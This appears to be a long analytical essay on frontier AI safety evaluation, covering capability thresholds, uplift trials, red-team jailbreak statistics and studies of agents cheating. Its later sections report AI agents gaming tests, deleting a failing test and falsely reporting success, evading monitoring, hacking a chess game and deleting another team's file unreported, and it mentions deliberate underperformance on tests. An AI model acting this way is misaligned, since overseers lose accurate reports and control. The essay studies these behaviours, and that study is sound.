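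Time and equipment affect test results as much as willingness does. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, Astra had to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and break into it, with up to 64 subordinate copies of itself working in parallel. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so a tester who stopped the run after a day would have recorded a failure. Scoring rules can also change the result. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average. Nine out of ten is the more relevant figure if an attacker can try repeatedly without being noticed.

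OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound for these reasons, but nobody knows how much more capable the models really are. Early versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tried to allow for this gap by specifying figures. According to the changelog in the 2026 version, they called for using 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries, because the science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. A model might also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test, which makes the gap even harder to estimate.

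Scores can also overstate a model's abilities. In a test called ExploitBench, the model receives a known flaw in a browser's code and must turn it into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but on one task it failed to exploit the flaw provided and instead used a different one recalled from training. OpenAI suspects that such recall inflated the score. On a biological test that asked which of five proteins would bind to a target, some interim versions of Astra found a label in the test's software showing that exactly one was correct. OpenAI has retired that test.

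### When models outgrow the test

A test is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Tests tend to saturate just as a developer needs to know how far past a threshold its models have gone. OpenAI has dropped the two tests that it used for its High cyber threshold because models had saturated them, and it is considering dropping two of the four biological tests above. OpenAI used ExploitBench for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra got full marks on it even at the lowest level of effort. The company then built a replacement from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

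When a test is new, nobody has had time to check its cut-off against other evidence. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology concerns whether a model could help an expert create a novel pathogen. To test for this, OpenAI kept one existing test and added three based on unpublished laboratory data. It set the cut-offs for the three new tests partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four tests. On one of the new tests, which involved predicting how well three bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals, it scored at most 0.45 against a cut-off of 0.75. It came closer on the test that OpenAI kept, which involved predicting how well altered versions of a virus used to deliver genes would assemble, scoring 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600.

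These shortfalls are some evidence that Astra cannot design pathogens. But the tasks are very different from designing weapons (one concerns a human protein and another a virus that infects bacteria), and OpenAI expects to change both the methods and the cut-offs. If the 14 experts had chosen a threshold of 0.45 for the coronavirus test, Astra would have reached it.

### The thresholds in force

Anthropic and OpenAI agree fairly closely on biological weapons and much less on everything else. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework with Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

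| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | High: meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Model can replace the world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new agent with the model, or the model can make one without people |
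| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this for many well-defended critical systems, or carries out novel attacks from a general instruction |
| Automated AI research | Model could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
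| Sabotage by the model itself | Model has enough access and independence that serious sabotage is plausible | No separate threshold, but High and Critical models need a report on safeguards against it |

The rows on AI research contain some of the few numbers in either document, and the numbers differ. If automation tripled the speed of progress for a sustained period, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would still be short of the fivefold speed-up in its Critical definition. A superhuman research agent would also meet OpenAI's definition.

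Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes one for harmful manipulation, which neither of the other two companies has. OpenAI used to track persuasion, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved it to the company's ordinary usage rules. Google DeepMind also sets alert levels on its tests below the critical levels, so a model should set off a warning before it becomes dangerous. This is a sensible way to address under-elicitation if the gap between the alert and critical levels is wide enough.

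A model can cross a threshold only if somebody has foreseen the danger and found a way to measure it. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi objected that these criteria restrict the framework to specific, named things that might go wrong. The measurability requirement is the most troubling of the five, because a danger can be severe even if nobody can measure it. OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that it is still studying, including a model's capacity to undermine its own safeguards, but these have less definite consequences.

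### Starting from the risk instead

Capability thresholds don't specify how much risk a company will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argued that companies should decide this first. Other industries set explicit limits on risk. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

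A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model can add to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Koessler and colleagues think such a limit would bring companies' decisions closer to what society cares about and let them spend on safety consistently across different dangers. It would also make it harder to decide, after seeing an inconvenient result, that the risk was acceptable all along. Companies could still change their precautions as better ones appear, since the limit applies to the risk that remains after precautions are taken.

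The main objection to basing decisions on risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably. A company would also have an incentive to produce low estimates, and somebody would have to decide how much harm a useful technology may be allowed to cause. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company state its risk threshold, map the steps by which an AI model could lead to harm, and work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. The company then uses that level as its capability threshold and relies mainly on it for day-to-day decisions. Until risk estimates improve, the risk threshold should inform these decisions but not dictate them.

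An example with invented numbers illustrates the method. Suppose society will accept a model that adds at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Suppose also that 20 novices a year would attempt an attack with the model's help, and that each would have a 0.1% chance of success without it. If the model raises each novice's chance to *s*, the added risk is about 20 × (*s* − 0.1%), which reaches one percentage point when *s* is 0.15%. The capability threshold is then the level of model capability that raises a novice's chance from 0.1% to 0.15%.

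If only two novices a year would try, the same limit allows *s* to rise to 0.6%. Safeguards that denied the model's help to 18 of the original 20 novices would have the same effect. Guessing two terrorists instead of 20 therefore raises the permitted increase tenfold. No existing test can convert a score of 63% on a set of virology questions into a novice's chance of success.

I take this as an argument for doing the exercise anyway.

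A company that sets its threshold at the 80th percentile of experts has also made guesses about attackers and their odds of success, but outsiders cannot see or dispute those guesses.

### Thresholds without numbers, and thresholds that move

Companies have mostly not taken this advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing whether they would pause development, which makes it hard for outsiders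 to tell whether a company has kept its word.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are harsh for a young field. The scores also measure what companies promise in writing, and companies may do more or less than they promise. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the immaturity of the science cannot explain the gap between those two scores.

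Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Anthropic's policy has changed a good deal, and its changelog makes this unusually easy to follow. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded one threshold, for models that can copy and sustain themselves, to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. It had concluded that this ability, at the level first chosen, did not call for stronger safeguards. It also stopped naming in advance the tests that would decide whether a model had reached a threshold, and instead required a positive case that the model was far enough from each one.

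The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That may well be right, but the policy makes the response to a threshold depend on other companies' behaviour, which capability tests do not measure.

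Anthropic later made smaller revisions. In May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons. In July it specified that the threshold for automated research is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up the work but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same. The company reasons that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, which it admits has proven difficult to define.

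The 2023 thresholds were guesses, so it can be reasonable to revise them. But a developer learns most about its thresholds when a model gets near them, which is also when the developer has most to gain from moving them. A developer could ease suspicion about its motives by stating, with each revision, whether any model it has already built would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

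### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. The company gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

Finding a flaw in software is a different skill from exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

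The better-supported half of the evidence matters more to the decision to restrict the model, because attackers do not need to discover new flaws if they can quickly exploit public ones that many users have not yet patched. The benefit to defenders is less certain. They gain most from a model that finds flaws before anyone else does, although a working exploit helps them decide which repairs are urgent. The seven-month estimate also implies a limit to what the restriction could achieve, since other models would match Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation by about November 2026 if they merely kept to the trend.

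But the episode is a poor example of a tripwire. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy covers cyberattacks, and the changelog lists no removal of a threshold since the February rewrite. Anthropic seems to have acted on its own judgement of the test results. It may have judged well, but nobody outside the company could have known beforehand which result would lead it to withhold a model, or which safeguards would be enough for it to release one publicly, as it did with Fable 5, a model of the same class.

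OpenAI's written threshold might not have covered the case either. The first part of its Critical definition requires a model both to identify unknown flaws and to develop exploits for them. A model that had improved sharply only at exploitation would not meet that requirement. It would have to qualify under the second part, which requires planning and carrying out novel attacks from a general instruction.

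### Acting before the harm

The best argument for capability thresholds is that developers can set them before a dangerous model exists and act on them before anyone is hurt. Developers cannot do this with incident reports, and can do it only crudely with training compute.

Astra is the clearest example so far. OpenAI published its definition of Critical cyber capability in April 2025. About 16 months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of preliminary results, it could not rule out that Astra met the definition. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had convinced the company by 1 September that Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later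 with tighter limits on advanced hacking work. Because OpenAI had committed to the definition in advance and used it throughout, it could hardly claim afterwards that such an ability was harmless.

The evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold was strong, though some results pointed the other way. Astra broke into the official release of the browser after another 12 hours of work, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The definition refers to "many" such systems without giving a number. OpenAI could have used that vagueness to stay below the threshold, but it chose the more cautious reading.

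The 2025 framework is less specific about the response than about the definition. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but does not describe those safeguards. The company therefore had to decide which safeguards were adequate when it already had the model and a commercial reason to release it. Some training continued under stricter controls in the meantime. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training more fully.

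The threshold also did not cause the whole slowdown. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks because agents running one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model as Critical, so the models responsible for the break-in were all below the company's highest threshold.

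## Experiments that measure how much AI helps people do harm

A virology test measures what a model knows, but a novice also has to understand the model's advice and carry it out. Uplift studies test how much a model helps people in practice. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model on a safe stand-in for part of a dangerous task, then compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for instance by being more determined.

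This comparison comes much closer than a benchmark score to answering the question in the American laws, which is what a model adds to the information people can already get elsewhere. A control group with ordinary internet access but no AI is a fair test of how far people get without the model.

Companies' biological thresholds call for "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that this ambiguity leaves each developer to judge how much uplift is too much. Measured uplift also depends on the baseline, which is the tools of 2023 for Anthropic and those of 2021 for OpenAI. If a company compared each new model only with the one before it, three models in a row could each double a novice's chance of success, and no single comparison would show that the chance had risen eightfold.

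### Plans on paper

Most uplift studies have tested planning because it doesn't require anyone to handle anything dangerous. Two studies from early 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. In one, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (*p* = 0.64). This means that if the model had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. This *p* is a different quantity from the probability of harm in the earlier formula.

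OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. With the model, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic's trials found larger effects. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Gupta and colleagues list scores of 2.53 times the control group's with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Sonnet 4. The trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. With so few people, luck could account for much of either ratio, but the results justified a precaution.

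By April 2026 Anthropic was testing people with more training, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, against 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But Anthropic's cut-off for a notable result was an average below 1.8, and even the best procedure contained two critical errors, so none would have worked.

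Some of the differences between the groups may be noise. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than people using its successor, although they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

In June, Anthropic reported an exercise in which six teams used Claude Mythos 5 to design protection for a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With only three teams on each side, the result is weak evidence. If all six teams were equally good, teams without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five, and they would still do so fairly often if the teams with specialists were slightly better.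 Every team used the model, so we don't know how they would have ranked without it.

The largest planning study came from Amazon in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with little scientific training to plan fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots. Some used a search engine, others an unreleased model, and a third group planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. Expert graders did not know who had used the model. Amazon had decided in advance to count uplift as material only if some measure had a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of its scale in both new and revised plans.

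Only the radiological plans met this rule. Amazon then adjusted the model's training and filters, and found no material uplift when it repeated the test. Setting the rule beforehand prevented the company from choosing a convenient one later, but the rule is biased towards finding no material uplift. A model that greatly improved new plans and did nothing for existing ones would not count as giving material uplift, even though an attacker needs only one good plan. Such a difference is plausible, because in at least one of the four areas the effects on new and revised plans were significant and in opposite directions.

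### Questions on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with several frontier models. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). The accuracies differ by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect.

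Novices with models scored 28% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. Experts without models scored 22%, but they had at most half an hour per question. The sample was small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, and 47 with some scientific and programming experience did the computer tasks.

The advantage disappeared in one long virology exercise, where people scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers suspect this happened because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the models could not help by finding it. That explanation is uncertain, because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests. If it is right, some of the apparent gain in biological skill comes from better literature searches.

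### Novices in a laboratory

A model could also help people while they work in the laboratory. Anthropic points out that a website cannot give real-time assistance when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. Two small pilots in 2025 did not settle whether this matters. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared novices using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with novices using the internet alone, but it had only ten participants, too few for a statistically significant result. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported no evidence of uplift in Anthropic's own small laboratory study. It also noted that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet, and their success left little room to detect any benefit from the model.

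The best laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Massachusetts research organisation Active Site. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had no AI. Participants had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, among other tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

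Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The confidence interval is wide enough that access could have cut the chance of success to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6.

Some of the detailed results suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, against 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of people reached the stage in the group with models. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They designed this pooled analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

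The models of 2025 could already outscore most virologists on written questions, so the small effect surprised many people. The effect may have been small partly because novices struggled to use the models. Two in five never uploaded a picture to a model, and the models often gave wrong answers to questions about DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### How many people a trial needs

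The power of a study is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If a share *a* of people succeed without the model and a share *b* succeed with it, the number needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group.

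| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | about 46 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | about 78,000 |

A study with ten people in each group is far too small for this purpose. If nobody in the control group succeeded, at least five of the ten people with the model would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if the model doubled the true success rate from 5% to 10%, five or more would succeed in only about one in 600 such studies. A developer that found no significant difference in this small a study would have little basis for calling the model safe, because the sample size could explain the result.

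Active Site's trial was far bigger but still too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The last row of the table uses the invented numbers from the earlier example of a risk threshold. No trial could detect a rise that small. Researchers therefore have to study steps that people complete fairly often, or grade partial progress, which needs fewer participants. Anthropic could find a significant difference with 18 biologists because it counted errors instead of successes.

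### From a step to an attack

Results for single steps then have to be combined. Suppose an attack needs five independent steps and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If a model raises each chance by a factor of 1.4, to 28%, the overall chance rises to about 0.17%, more than five times as high. So a modest effect on each step could produce a large effect overall. But real steps are not independent, because someone who is good at one is likely to be good at the next. Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.3 for the three core tasks together, slightly below their estimate for a single typical task.

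Active Site's participants also skipped some of the hardest parts of a real attempt: obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and combining the separate tasks into one project. Their success rates may therefore overstate how well a real novice would do. On the other hand, they had 156 hours, whereas Anthropic's threshold in 2025 was based on an attacker with up to a year. Paid participants may also give up sooner than a fanatic would.

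Planning studies stop even earlier, so graders have to guess whether a plan would work. The more sceptical graders in Amazon's study gave AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing the intended mass casualties, an estimate nobody can check by carrying out the plans. Laboratory uplift and real-world harm may also grow at different rates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of Active Site's trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

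I think the focus on novices is a bigger weakness than any of these. A trained biologist needs less help to become dangerous, and may get more help from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts gained more than the students, though not significantly, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more capable help to people with more expertise. A null result for novices therefore does little to rule out uplift for a small team of disaffected scientists. In an essay for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the Active Site trial's researchers explained that testing such teams is harder because experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

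Trial results also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after it ended. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The METR essay proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests used for each release are still reliable. This would work for a model whose safeguards the developer can tighten later, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

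### Hacking

The comparable studies of hacking are less informative. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice who used an AI tool to attempt challenges from the previous year's Austrian competition. It compared the novice's performance with that of 29 earlier contestants, so it cannot separate the tool's effect from the novice's own talent. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers a live 24-hour contest in which people worked with an AI assistant while AI agents attempted the same challenges alone. Comparing those scores shows how much people improve on what AI achieves alone, but measuring how much AI helps people would also require scores from people working without it.

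Uplift studies may matter less for hacking than for biology, where a person has to do the physical work. A model that can break into a browser by itself, as Astra did, needs very little from its user, so testing the model alone comes much closer to measuring the danger.

### What a null result is worth

A null result should not be dismissed just because the study could have been larger. If finding a significant uplift would be evidence of danger, not finding one is some evidence against it, and the strength of that evidence depends on the study's statistical power.

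Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to double novices' odds of success or to make no difference. A study with 36% power and a 5% false-alarm rate then finds no effect. The chance of this result is 64% if the model helps and 95% if it doesn't, so the person's belief that the model helps should fall from 50% to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. If the study had 95% power, the same result should lower that belief to 5%.

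Active Site's result is stronger evidence against a dramatic effect than against a doubling. A rough calculation from its success rates suggests that a gain of more than about seven percentage points is unlikely, whereas Hong and colleagues had planned for a gain of more than 21. According to the METR essay, the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. They were right to, at least for mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours of training in how to use them.

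A null result can justify relaxing a safeguard only if researchers state beforehand the smallest uplift that matters and the confidence interval excludes it. If the true success rate is 5% with or without the model, a trial needs about 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of five percentage points. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, a trial of 600 people would cost about $7.5 million, though probably less because most of the costs are fixed.

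The trial would also need a current model without safeguards, people who know how to get the most out of it, and a task that some of the control group can complete. Its result would still apply only to attackers like the participants. A rule like Amazon's, which counts uplift only if it is statistically significant, gives companies little reason to pay for such a trial, because testing fewer people makes a significant result less likely.

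## Red-team findings

Several of the uplift trials used models without their usual safeguards, because the researchers wanted to know how much the models could help. Most users get models with safeguards, so a developer also needs to know how easily someone could get past them, and whether a model that works alone for hours will break rules its user expects it to follow. Red-teamers study both problems by trying to cause them.

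A red-team exercise produces a record of failures, with notes on what the tester and the model did. A good one also records the number of attempts, so readers can calculate a failure rate. Red-teaming has wide support. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, recommends it before release wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

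Red-teaming is much better at establishing danger than safety, because one successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but it might still fail however many attacks it has withstood. Even so, a single success does not establish how often an attack would work or how much harm would follow. In the dispute over Fable, for example, Anthropic accepted that there was a bypass but denied that it added much danger.

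### Three hundred failed attempts

Failed attempts are still evidence, and a short calculation gives their worth. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

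After 300 failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 attempts would fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. At that rate, someone who could try 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers would need three million failures in a row.

The rule assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones, but real attackers adapt. They drop what fails and build on what partly works. If 300 attempts are all variations on ten ideas, they may provide little more evidence than ten attempts, for which the exact bound is 26%. Once someone finds a method that works, others can copy it, and their chance of success may jump from under 1% to near certainty. No calculation from the testers' failures can limit the success rate of a method that none of them thought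 of. Anthropic's success rate for its new Fable filter has the same weakness, since it covers only the reported technique.

### A contest with 5.7 million attempts

The security startup Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of one from November 2026. Over twelve days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to about two dozen models and got past the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also reports that, on a separate benchmark, attacks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time.

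The table converts these rates into the chance of at least one success, treating attempts as independent.

| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra, contest) | 6% | 26% | 95% |
| 2.9% (GPT-6.2 Astra, biological benchmark) | 44% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, contest) | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A safeguard's value therefore depends heavily on how long an attacker can keep trying. If the developer notices and blocks an attacker after 20 attempts on the most resistant model, the attacker has about a 6% chance of success. If nobody notices, an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed. In the earlier formula, *r*, the share of expected loss that a precaution removes, depends on account monitoring as well as on the model's refusals.

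The contest also shows that real attempts are far from independent. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter of those who took part, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others may hardly have tried, but skill and the reuse of working methods surely explain part of the gap. A developer that recruited its testers only from the other three-quarters would have found no breaks.

### Models that cheat

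Testers study a model's own conduct by giving an AI agent a task with an opportunity to cheat and watching whether it does. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan does this with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

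GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. These figures are averages over the 25 scenarios, so they can hide differences between scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%, and a user whose work resembled that scenario would have reason to worry.

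The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found models cheating while it was testing how well they hack. Each task had rules about what was off limits, and no one had prompted the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five models over 475 runs each, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The difference between those two is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) could be chance. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats the rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that screened the runs may have missed some cases.

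Testers can miss many cases of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Under the basic instructions, 37.1% of successes involved cheating. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in just 0.3% of the logs from a hacking benchmark. Dreadnode's figure is a share of successes rather than of all runs, but it still amounts to about 15% of runs, some fifty times NIST's share. Newer models may cheat more, or the earlier audit may have been less thorough. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the testers searched.

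### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Sceptics object that testers design situations to produce the bad behaviour they report. That is a fair criticism of a chess experiment by Palisade Research, an American non-profit. As Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Palisade told models to win against a chess program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, and the older o1-preview tried to in 36% of its 123 runs. A model that takes "win" literally can obey only by hacking, so the 88% mostly measures how o3 handles an order it cannot carry out by playing fairly. It would be a mistake to extrapolate that figure to ordinary use of o3.

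Severe misbehaviour appears to be much less common in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions of agents writing software. They found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severe misreporting of success in about another 2%. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so they are not a random sample of all use. Still, at those rates, a company whose agents ran a million sessions a day would face about 20,000 severe cases of each kind daily.

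Defenders of staged scenarios reply that these scenarios reveal a model's dispositions before anyone depends on it. Similarly, crash tests show what a collision does to passengers, but nobody uses them to estimate how often drivers crash. Impossible tasks also arise unintentionally. AISI once misconfigured a test so that no one could solve it, and the model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. One of the Transluce sessions, which took place in someone's real project, resembles the chess result on a smaller scale. An agent that could not convert a software test deleted it and reported the conversion as complete.

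This reply works only if conduct in one setting predicts conduct in another. Cawley (2026) quotes a strong version of that claim and states it in the title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research that gives the claim some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. But a model's tendency to cheat is not fixed. In the Dreadnode study, explicit warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although eight models still achieved some successes by cheating under the strictest wording, and four cheated more after a warning.

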